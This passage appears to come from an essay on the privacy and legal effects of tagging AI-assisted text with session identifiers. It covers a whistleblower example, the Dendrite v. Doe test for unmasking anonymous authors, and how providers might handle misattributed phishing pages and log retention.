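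Suppose an employee uses a chatbot to polish an anonymous post about safety violations at a factory. The session might contain the author's job title, a first draft that names colleagues, and a question about whether the company can fire whistleblowers. If every AI-assisted text carried a session identifier, the employer would know which provider to take to court and which record to demand. People who expect this may avoid using chatbots or decide not to write at all.

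US courts already face a similar problem when someone sues an anonymous internet user. Many follow *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey decision that requires the plaintiff to try to notify the author, identify the exact statements at issue and produce evidence for the claim. The court then weighs the strength of the case against the author's right to speak anonymously. Courts could apply the same test before ordering a provider to reveal who is behind a session identifier. A factory suing over a post, for example, would have to show that the post was probably defamatory, not just embarrassing. The test wouldn't protect users if the provider voluntarily answered private requests, or if the court was in a country where criticising the government is a crime.

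People can also lose their privacy because of an artifact someone else made. If a phisher copies a page from a student's security project, along with its identifier, the provider's staff may read the student's entire session before they realise the mistake. Meanwhile, an automatic suspension could lock the student out of unrelated work. The provider can limit the damage by first comparing the phishing page with the session's recorded output, and opening the rest of the session only if that output contains the harmful part.

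Deleting session logs early can hurt the person under suspicion. The student may need the log to prove that someone else added the code that steals passwords. If the complaint arrives after six weeks and the provider has kept the identifier and the account name but deleted the log, the remaining record still links the student to the page, but the evidence that could clear them is gone. A provider that keeps the table longer than the transcripts could avoid this by also storing a digest of each file the agent produced. The digest would show that the phishing page differs from the file the student's session created, although it couldn't show who changed it.
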